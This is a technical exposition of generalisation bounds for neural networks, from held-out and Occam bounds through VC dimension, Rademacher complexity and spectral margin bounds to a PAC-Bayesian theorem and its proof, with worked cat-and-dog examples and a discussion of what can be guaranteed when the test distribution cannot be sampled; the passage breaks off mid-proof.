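# Generalisation bounds from complexity measures and PAC-Bayesian theory, and their use when the test distribution cannot be sampled

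## What a generalisation bound claims, and what "no test samples" can mean

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error a trained model will make on new data. The limit combines the model's error on its training data with a measure of the model's complexity. The theory goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Valiant's framework is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

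Interest in these theorems revived with deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. Such a network can often fit its training data perfectly. Under the older theory that is a warning sign, yet many of these networks do well on new data. Some researchers also hope to use the theorems to tell how well a model will perform where nobody can test it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what "cannot test" means.

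### True error, training error and the gap between them

Suppose a developer has 60,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs, trains a neural network on 50,000 of them to tell the animals apart, and sets the other 10,000 aside.

The network's true error, or risk, is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph from a stated distribution. (For tasks other than classification, the risk is the expected loss.) The same network has different true errors on pictures that pet owners take with their phones and pictures from a night-vision camera. Nobody can observe a true error directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. The training error, or empirical risk, is the share of the 50,000 training photographs that the network mislabels. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, so a network with a training error of 1% and a true error of 3.5% has a gap of 2.5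 percentage points.

To connect observed error to true error, the theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each photograph comes from the same distribution and none depends on the others. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls independent draws from that distribution his only unverifiable assumption, and all his results depend on it. The assumption is easy to violate. For example, ten frames of the same dog from one burst count as ten examples but carry little more information than one.

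An i.i.d. sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so a bound comes with a confidence parameter δ and holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Guedj (2026), in *On generalisation and learning*, describes δ as "the probability of being misled by the training set". If many developers each drew their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, no more than about five in a hundred should get a bound below the true error. This rate describes the sampling procedure, not the chance that a particular network is bad.

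### The held-out bound

The simplest limit uses the 10,000 photographs that played no part in training. Write down 1 for each one the network mislabels and 0 for each one it gets right. Since the developer fixed the network before looking at these photographs, the entries behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, and the coin's bias is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, then says how rarely the average over m examples falls short of its expected value by ε or more:

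Pr( true error − observed error ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the held-out bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

If the network mislabels 300 of the 10,000, the observed error is 3%. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root is about 0.0122, so the upper bound on the true error is about 4.2%.

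The formula does not include the network's size, architecture or training method, so a network with a billion weights gets the same limit as a one-line rule with the same score. The margin of 1.2 points depends only on m and δ, and halving it takes four times as many photographs.

Langford recommends a sharper version that replaces Hoeffding's inequality with an exact binomial calculation. For 300 mistakes in 10,000, it gives roughly 3.3%. The two versions differ more when mistakes are rare. With no mistakes, the limit is at most ln(1/δ)/m, which is 0.03% here, while the square-root formula gives 1.2%. Langford describes the sharper version as "essentially, perfectly tight", so it is a hard standard for any other bound to meet.

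Reserving data for testing leaves less for training. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually reserve 10 to 35% of their data, and the network might have been better had it trained on those examples too. Langford points out that for some learning problems, the extra examples would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. This is one reason to want a bound that needs no reserved data.

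### Why the same formula fails on the training data

The coin-toss argument requires a network chosen before seeing the sample. If the developer used all the photographs for training and put the training error into the formula above, the result would be wrong, because the training searched for a network that does well on those photographs.

Suppose 1,024 classifiers label photographs by coin flip, so that each has a true error of 50%, and "training" means picking the one with the fewest mistakes on ten photographs. Each classifier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. When that happens, the training error is zero and the held-out formula, with m = 10 and δ = 0.05, gives a limit of 39%. If the chosen classifier makes one mistake, the limit is 49%, which is still below the true error. In nearly every draw of ten photographs, at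 least one classifier makes no more than one mistake, so a limit that should fail at most 5% of the time fails almost always.

The repair is to demand a limit that holds for all the candidates together, whichever one the search ends up with. Closeness of training error and true error for every model in a class at once goes by the name of uniform convergence. With N candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most N times the chance for one, so the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality becomes N·exp(−2mε²), and the margin becomes

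√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

For the 1,024 coin-flippers and ten photographs, the margin is 70 points. The limit is now correct but useless, since a coin flip guarantees 50%. With 10,000 photographs the margin shrinks to 2.2 points, which is still wider than the 1.2 points for a single classifier fixed in advance, because the developer searched among 1,024.

Most generalisation bounds have this shape. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton course notes, gives a rough template in which the gap is at most about √( (C + ln(1/δ)) / m ), where C stands for complexity. This limit grows with C and shrinks as the sample grows. Depending on the bound, C can be the logarithm of the number of candidates, as above, or a quantity that depends on a network's architecture and weights.

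A complexity measure is a number meant to rise with the generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) allow such a measure to depend on the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but not on a validation set, because that would introduce held-out examples.

A bound is vacuous when it gives no better limit than we would have without it, such as an error of 100%, or 50% for a choice between cats and dogs in equal numbers. Vacuous bounds are still true theorems. They are common for neural networks because the template gives a limit below 100% only when C is smaller than m, and many networks have more weights than training examples. If C were the number of weights, a network with a million weights and 50,000 training photographs would get a limit of around 450%.

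The numerical value of a bound for one trained model is called a certificate, or a "risk certificate" in recent work such as *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025). A certificate depends on the choice of theorem as well as on the model and the data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several theorems on language models that assess the safety of other systems' outputs. Some theorems gave certificates about 0.015 higher on average than the tightest theorem did, and others about 0.069 higher. If the true error is a few percent, a difference of 0.069 would be larger than the error itself.

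### Guaranteeing, ranking and explaining

People want three different things from these bounds, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

One is a guarantee: a number that the true error will not exceed, which somebody could rely on before putting the network to a high-stakes use. Here only the size of the certificate counts, and its natural competitor is the held-out bound. So far the held-out approach wins. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. *Basics of generalization theory* draws the blunt conclusion that an experimenter who can hold out data does not need the theory for this purpose. (Guedj mentions a further use of the same number, as something to minimise during training.)

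A measure can rank networks correctly even if its values are inaccurate. A developer with twenty candidate networks may only want to know which has the smallest gap, and a measure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can still identify it, as long as the factor is the same for every network. Jiang and colleagues tested how well 40 complexity measures rank networks. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different settings and checked whether the networks with higher values of each measure also had larger gaps. A vacuous bound may do well on such a test, and a fairly tight one may do badly if the networks' gaps differ by less than the slack in the bound.

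The third aim is to explain why learning works at all by identifying which features of the architecture, the training algorithm and the data lead to a small gap. The Princeton notes describe this as the real purpose of the theory. A good ranking is not enough to explain the gap because, as Jiang and colleagues warn, a setting such as the batch size might change both the measure and the gap even if neither affects the other.

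A tight certificate does not necessarily explain generalisation either. Picard-Weibel and colleagues make this argument about a common practice in PAC-Bayesian theory, where the bounds apply to a probability distribution over models and penalise its distance from a reference distribution, the prior. To get small certificates, researchers often construct the prior from one part of the training data and compute the bound on the rest. The result is usually close to what they would get by training on the first part and testing on the second. The certificate is valid, but most of the learning happens before the theorem is applied, so the theorem explains little about why that learning went well.

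### Five levels of access to the target distribution

So far, the developer has wanted the network to perform well on photographs from the same distribution as the training photographs. In general, the two distributions can differ. The source distribution is the one that produced the training data, and the target distribution is the one on which the developer wants the network to perform well. Any difference between them is called a distribution shift. What anyone can know about performance on the target distribution depends on what data they have from it.

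| Access to the target distribution | In the cat-and-dog example | What is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test examples | 10,000 labelled photographs outside the training set | The held-out bound |
| Only the training sample, from the same distribution | All 60,000 photographs go into training | A bound from training error and complexity |
| Unlabelled test inputs | Photographs from a new camera, without labels | Estimates, or limits that rest on an assumption about the labels |
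| A formal description | A formula or program that generates the pictures | Estimates from the weights and the description |
| Nothing | Photographs from a camera that does not exist yet | No limit without an assumption about what stays the same |

The phrase "without samples" is confusing because people use it for different rows of this table. When Picard-Weibel and colleagues write of guarantees "without the need to set aside any data", they mean the case where only the training sample is available. But the training sample is a large labelled sample from the target distribution. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes bounds of this type as using the same set twice, first to train the model and then to evaluate the bound. Theorems for this case exist, and the open question is how tight their bounds are.

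"No test samples" means something else when there is a formal description of the inputs, or no information about them at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, describes estimating a network's expected loss "without relying on input-output samples", starting from the weights and a mathematical description of the inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and approximates these and similar statistics for each layer's activations in turn, until it reaches the average output. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it outperformed sampling with the same amount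 of compute, across amounts spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

That result is impressive but narrow. The estimates are accurate on average over random weights, whereas a bound would limit the error for the particular network being studied. Training also puts structure into weights, and ARC acknowledges in its post that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using such structure in its estimators. Somebody also has to supply the description. Wu and colleagues suggest that one exists for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, but there is no such formula for photographs of pets. Similarly, ARC points out that somebody has to measure how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, because those frequencies can't be calculated.

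Unlabelled inputs can partly substitute for labelled test samples. They show how the new photographs differ from the old ones, but the same photographs could all have the opposite labels from those the developer expects. Any bound on the error therefore has to assume something about how labels relate to inputs.

The difficulty is greater when there are no samples from the target distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a cat-and-dog classifier whose training images all have a red pixel in the top left corner. One possible network tells cats from dogs. Another does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow. If the 10,000 held-out photographs also have the red pixel, both networks make the same 300 mistakes and have the same 4.2% limit on their error. If the first network keeps its 3% error on photographs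 with a yellow pixel, the second has an error of 97% on them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same point about models in general, that infinitely many functions fit the training data but differ elsewhere. We expect a real network not to swap cats and dogs over one pixel because of our beliefs about which functions networks tend to learn. Neither the training error nor the held-out error provides evidence for that expectation. Aaronson and colleagues cite earlier results showing that no guarantee is possible without some relationship between the training and test distributions.

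## Bounds from a network's architecture and weights

Suppose the developer trains on every labelled photograph and keeps none for testing. A bound on the true error then needs a value for the complexity C, which must come from the architecture, the weights or the training data. The oldest method is to count the models that training could have chosen. Many later methods still count models, but treat two as one when the difference between them hardly matters. From here on, n is the number of training examples.

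### Counting models and counting bits

The generalisation bound for N candidate models, with its penalty of √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ), uses the union bound, which gives each model an equal share, δ/N, of the permitted failure probability δ.

The shares don't have to be equal. Give each model h the share δ·P(h), where the numbers P(h) are positive and add up to at most 1. The failure probabilities still sum to at most δ, and the penalty for model h becomes

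√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The list of models can now be infinite, and the penalty differs from model to model. We must choose the prior P before seeing the data, but it doesn't have to be accurate. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that a poor choice only makes the bound loose.

One natural choice gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. Write each model as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. By a result called Kraft's inequality, the values 2^(−length) then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as P(h). An ordinary computer file does not meet this condition, because nothing in it marks where it ends, but putting the file's length in front solves the problem. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) puts the cost of this for a C-bit file at 2 log₂ C + 1 bits. Leaving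 out the single extra bit, which is negligible, we get the Occam bound, named after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable:

true error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the three terms for a model with a 1,000-bit description are about 693, 14 and 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 8.4 percentage points. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has a 32-million-bit description, and its penalty is 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points. To bring the penalty below 50 points, the developer would have to describe the whole network in about 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes), or 0.036 bits per weight.

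Encoding the length more efficiently helps much less than shortening the model's description itself. The code in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* takes 16 bits instead of 21 to record the length of a 1,000-bit file. The length of the shortest possible description, the model's Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed in general, but any compressed file from which a fixed program can rebuild the network gives a valid C. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that networks trained on real data are often highly compressible. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses this compressibility to produce certificates for image classifiers, which a later section covers.

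### VC dimension

When C is a count of bits, storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 halves it, although the network may give exactly the same answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class of models can label a given set of inputs.

With two possible labels, n inputs have 2ⁿ labellings. A class of models shatters a set of n inputs if its models, between them, produce all 2ⁿ labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, classifiers that answer "cat" whenever a photograph's brightness exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. They can give either label to one photograph, but with two photographs, no threshold makes the darker one a cat and the brighter one a dog.

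A class with VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n inputs when n is larger than d, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is much larger than d. This number can replace N in the union bound, after an extra argument to handle inputs outside the sample. The penalty is then of order √(d/n), so the bound is useful only when there are far more than d training examples.

For modern networks, d is very large. These networks are usually built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W·L·log W. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least another constant times W·L·log(W/L),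 so for realistic depths no proof can improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

Their construction shows how a network can memorise more labels than it has weights. Suppose each input specifies one of 1,000 stored numbers and one of 20 binary digits in that number. The developer picks the numbers so that their digits spell out the desired 20,000 labels. The first layer selects the number, and the later layers strip off its digits until they reach the right one. One weight holds 20 labels, and with more layers the network can read more digits. (Real training is unlikely to find such weights, but the VC dimension includes every setting of the weights, likely or not.)

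A weight's position also affects the upper bound on the VC dimension, because each weight counts once for every layer from its own to the output. Weights near the input therefore contribute most. For example, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units that takes 28-by-28-pixel colour images and gives one output has about 1.73 million weights. The explicit formula limits its VC dimension to about 116 million, over two thousand times the 50,000 training examples. The true value may be lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to give a useful bound.

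### Rademacher complexity and the random-label experiment

The VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of inputs, which may look nothing like real data such as photographs. Rademacher complexity uses the training inputs instead. To compute it, we label each input +1 or −1 by a coin toss, find the model in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the product of label and output over the training set. We then average the result over many rounds of coin tosses. A class containing a single model has complexity 0, because the model agrees with half the labels on average, and a class that can match any labels has complexity 1.

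For two classes, the corresponding bound is

true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 1.8 percentage points, so the bound is useful if the networks fit random labels poorly.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether they are. The researchers trained several kinds of network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. They trained the networks on the true labels and again on random labels, with the same training settings. The table gives the results for networks trained without explicit regularisation (additions to training that are supposed to prevent overfitting).

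| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. They still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the generalisation gap rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2%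 training accuracy on random labels with no tuning for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d numbers each. They project all the inputs onto one direction, so that each becomes a single number, and sort these numbers. Each input then gets a hidden ReLU unit that switches on just below its number, so the first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be solved for one at a time, each correcting the output for one more input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 colour pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has.

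The experiment shows that a whole family of bounds is vacuous. Drawing labels at random gives a legitimate data distribution, so the theorems apply to it. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the images has the same penalty on random labels as on true ones. The penalty has to be around 90 points on random labels, because that is the actual gap, so it is also around 90 points on the true labels, where small Inception has a gap of 14. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given architecture both fail in this way. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one training example is replaced, also fails because it ignores how the labels are distributed.

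*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment is also evidence against the idea that training can reach only a small, simple set of the networks in the class. If the reachable set were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small, so the unavoidable errors on new random labels would also appear on the training data, but they don't. Appealing to regularisation does not answer this objection, since two common forms of it raised small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 91% of random labels with two forms switched on. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels once the researchers penalised large weights.

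The experiment does not rule out a useful Occam bound, because the bound's penalty depends on the particular trained network. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain the information in those labels, which is about 166,000 bits on average. Its penalty is then at least 107 points, which is above the true gap of 90. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, and so a smaller penalty. A useful bound therefore has to depend on what training produced, most obviously the trained weights.

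### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best-known bounds of this type. It uses the margin of each training example, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the best score for any other class. For every margin threshold γ and every setting of the weights at once, with probability at least 1 − δ,

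true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln(width) / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity R is the network's spectral complexity:

R = ( ∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖′ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

- Aᵢ is the matrix of weights in layer i, and ‖Aᵢ‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The number ρᵢ is the corresponding factor for the layer's nonlinear step, which is 1 for ReLU. The product over all layers therefore limits how much a small change in the input can change the scores.
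- Mᵢ is a reference matrix, which the developer fixes in advance. It can be zero, or for a network whose layers start out copying their input, the identity matrix. The distance ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖′ takes the difference in each unit's incoming weights, measures its length, and adds up these lengths over the layer. The bound gets worse as training moves the layers away from the reference.
- γ is the margin threshold. A larger γ shrinks the penalty, but more training examples fall below it and count as errors.
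- ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. For inputs of similar size it grows like √n, so with fixed weights and a fixed γ, the whole penalty falls like 1/√n.

The number of weights does not appear, and the width of the widest layer enters only through a logarithm.

The proof again uses counting. The networks with limited norms form an infinite class, but many of them give nearly the same scores on the n training inputs. The proof replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest one from a finite list, chosen so that the layer's outputs change only slightly. It then tracks, layer by layer, how much later layers can enlarge these changes. The number of combinations of matrices is the product of the lengths of the lists, and its logarithm gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

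Dividing by the margin is essential. If someone doubles all the weights in the last layer, the scores double but the network makes the same decisions. With a reference of zero, R and the margins both double, so R/γ is unchanged. A bound with γ but without the norms would be false, because rescaling the weights could make the margins arbitrarily large and the penalty arbitrarily small, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows. Using the norms without the margins doesn't work either. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual training loss keeps pushing the scores up after the training error reaches zero, so the size of the weights mostly depends on when the developer stopped training.

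The measure responds to the difference between true and random labels, which the VC dimension misses. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with each kind of label. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as expected for a harder problem. During training, the product of norms kept growing even after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed this growth. Neyshabur and colleagues found the same ordering of true and random labels with four norm-based measures on another type of network. These results support using the measures to compare networks, but they don't show that any of the resulting bounds is below 100%. Later work found that such norms can grow with the size of the training set, even fast enough to make a bound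 increase with more data.

### Why a product over layers becomes large

If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024 for ten layers and more than a million for twenty. The penalty shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so offsetting a factor of 1,024 takes about a million times as many examples.

Bounds that use other norms can be looser. *Generalization*, a chapter of course notes on the theory of neural networks, proves a simpler bound in which the Rademacher complexity is at most (2B)^L·r/√n. Here r is the length of the longest input and B is an upper limit on each layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that copies 512 numbers unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 22.6. A network of ten such layers (L = 10) returns its input unchanged, yet its factor (2B)^L is about 4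 × 10¹⁶.

The product of norms is a worst case, which an input reaches only if each layer's output points exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Real images are probably stretched far less. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky list as an open question whether the product can be replaced with some typical amount of stretching. They also prove that, for the class of all ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most s, the Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to s. A proof that uses only this product and treats the whole class at once therefore can't remove the product from the bound. A better bound needs some further property of trained networks that the worst networks in the class lack.

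### Bounds for the networks that training visits

One candidate for such a property is the path that training takes through the space of weights. A network with a million weights moves in a million dimensions, but a training run passes through only a thin set of points. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, compare bounds on the largest generalisation gap anywhere on that path. Most of them have roughly this form:

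largest gap on the path ≲ √( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

One measure of the path's complexity is its fractal dimension, which is how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. Another is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to some power, in the shortest tree connecting the visited points. This sum is small when the run stays within a few clusters.

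The dependence term is needed because the path depends on the training data, so its points can't be listed in advance. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) handles this by comparing the distribution of paths that training produces with a distribution fixed beforehand. This gives valid theorems, but Leroux and colleagues call the resulting terms essentially intractable for the optimisers people use.

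*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes the dependence term by assuming stability. If one training example is replaced, then for any network selected from the old path, the new path must contain one whose loss on every example differs by at most β, on average over the randomness in training. The theorem also requires a bounded loss and a limit on how fast the loss changes as the weights move within the visited set.

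The repaired bounds hold for the average over training samples, so they don't give a certificate with confidence 1 − δ for the sample at hand. They also contain the cube root of β. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and β is as small as 1/n, then with 50,000 examples the cube root is 0.027, and the constant part of the tree-based bound is already 11 percentage points before the path's complexity is included. β may not be that small. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that training is not uniformly stable over many passes through the data, although stability of the path is a different condition. Leroux and colleagues compare the bounds by their terms and assumptions but compute no certificates.

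### A bound that does not depend on the architecture

*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that contains no product over layers and does not include the network's width or depth. The bound depends on how far each test example lies from the closest training example, after the network's first layer has transformed both inputs. For a test example (x̃, ỹ) and a training example (x, y), the distance is |A₁(x̃ − x)| + |ỹ − y|. The average squared distance over the test set limits the test error, measured as squared loss.

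The theorem needs strong assumptions. The number of training examples cannot exceed the input dimension, and the inputs must be linearly independent. The layers must be ReLU layers that never get wider from input to output. The weights must also come from the paper's formula, in which the first layer fits all the training labels exactly by solving a linear system and the later layers pass the result along unchanged. Each later layer has a norm of 1, so the product of their norms is 1 at any depth. A more general theorem covers networks from ordinary training, but it includes a factor for how strongly the later layers can stretch their input. That factor is estimated in the experiments by the product of norms.

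On handwritten digits, with 20 to 200 training examples and one hidden layer, the bound averaged 1.22 times the test error for the constructed network and 34.5 times the test error for networks trained from random starting weights. These training sets are also far smaller than those normally used. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so it fails the condition on sample size by a factor of 16.

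According to the paper, the bound does not require the training and test data to have the same distribution. But the distance includes the test labels ỹ, so the developer with a new camera would need the labelled test set to compute the bound, and could use that set to measure the test error directly.

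## The PAC-Bayesian theorem and how it is proved

The penalty in the Occam bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe a network, including the last digits of each weight. Those digits rarely matter, since small random changes to the weights usually leave most of a network's answers unchanged. PAC-Bayesian theory uses this tolerance to reduce the penalty. It bounds the average error of a distribution over networks, which doesn't require specifying one network exactly.

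### The theorem and its variants

Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior P, which is a probability distribution over models. After training, the developer picks a posterior Q, another distribution over the same models, in any way at all. (The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to follow from P by Bayes' rule.) The complexity term is the KL divergence between the two,

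KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ]

where E_Q is the average over models h drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models to which P gives little probability. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Let r̂(h) be the training error of model h and r(h) its true error, and let r̂(Q) and r(Q) be the averages of these over models drawn from Q. The theorem compares the two averages with a small-letter kl, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins with probabilities q and p of heads:

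kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r̂(Q) ‖ r(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The upper bound on the true error is the largest p for which kl(r̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side, and it is found numerically. Matthias Seeger published a bound of this form in 2002. For n ≥ 8, Maurer reduced its logarithmic term from ln(2n) to ln(2√n) in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004).

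The square-root form is easier to read. As Langford notes, kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)² when p is above q, and substituting this gives

r(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n )

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, trace this form to David McAllester's 1998 work. The bound has the same structure as the earlier ones, with the KL divergence as the complexity C.

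A third version, by Olivier Catoni, is linear in the KL divergence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues state it as

r(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + λ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) + 1/(8nλ)

for any positive number λ that the developer fixes in advance. At the best λ, the right-hand side equals the square-root form without its ln(2√n) term. Since nobody knows the best λ beforehand, Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) spreads the failure probability over a list of values for such parameters.

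The linear version is most useful for training, because for a given λ the posterior with the smallest bound has an explicit formula. The formula multiplies the prior probability of each model by e^(−r̂(h)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the Gibbs posterior. A small λ concentrates the posterior on the models with the lowest training error, but increases its KL divergence from the prior.

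Other bounds remove the ln(2√n) term by multiplying the KL divergence by a constant above 1. Maurer points out that this loosens the bound when the divergence is large. With n = 50,000 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, removing the term subtracts only 6.1 nats, while even a constant of 1.01 adds 50.

### The proof

A union bound over infinitely many models would have to divide δ into infinitely many shares. The PAC-Bayesian proof replaces it with the change-of-measure inequality. For any function φ that gives each model a number,

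E_Q[ φ(h) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^φ(h) ]

To derive this, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q in which each model has the weight P(h)/Q(h):

ln E_P[ e^φ(h) ] ≥ ln E_Q[ (P(h)/Q(h)) · e^φ(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ φ(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ] = E_Q[ φ(h) ] − KL(Q‖P)

The first step drops only the models that Q never draws. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Neither step uses the probability distribution of the data, so the resulting inequality holds for every sample and every Q.

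Now let φ(h) = n·kl( r̂(h) ‖ r(h) ), which is large when a model's training error is far from its true error. By the inequality, a posterior can concentrate on such models only if they are common under the prior or if the posterior's KL divergence from the prior is large. Other choices of φ lead to other bounds. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) uses a multiple of r(h) − r̂(h) to get a linear bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) gives a general theorem that allows any convex function of the two errors.

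The next step is to limit the average of e^φ(h) over samples, for one model that does not depend on the sample. Suppose the model's true error is p. The probability that it makes exactly k mistakes on n independent examples is C(n,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. For a sample with k mistakes,

e^φ(h) = (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / ( p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) )

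When we multiply the two, p cancels, and summing over k gives

E_S[ e^φ(h) ] = Σ C(n,k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k) ≤ 2√n

where E_S is the average over samples. Each term is the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin with bias k/n. Most of these probabilities are of order 1/√n, and there are n + 1 of them, so the sum is of order √n. For n = 50,000, Maurer's more exact limit is about 282, and 2√n is 447. He also shows that a loss that takes values between 0 and 1 can't give a larger average than one that only takes the values 0 and 1.

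This step assumes that the training examples come from the distribution whose error we want to bound. The p in the probability of k mistakes cancels the p in e^φ(h) only because both are errors on the same distribution. The network that swaps cats and dogs when the corner pixel is yellow has an error of 3% on the training distribution and 97% on yellow-pixel photographs. If r(h) stood for the error on yellow-pixel photographs, the average of e^φ(h) would be at least e^163,000 instead of at most 447, and the rest of the proof would fail.

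The limit holds for each model separately, so it also holds for the average over models drawn from the prior:

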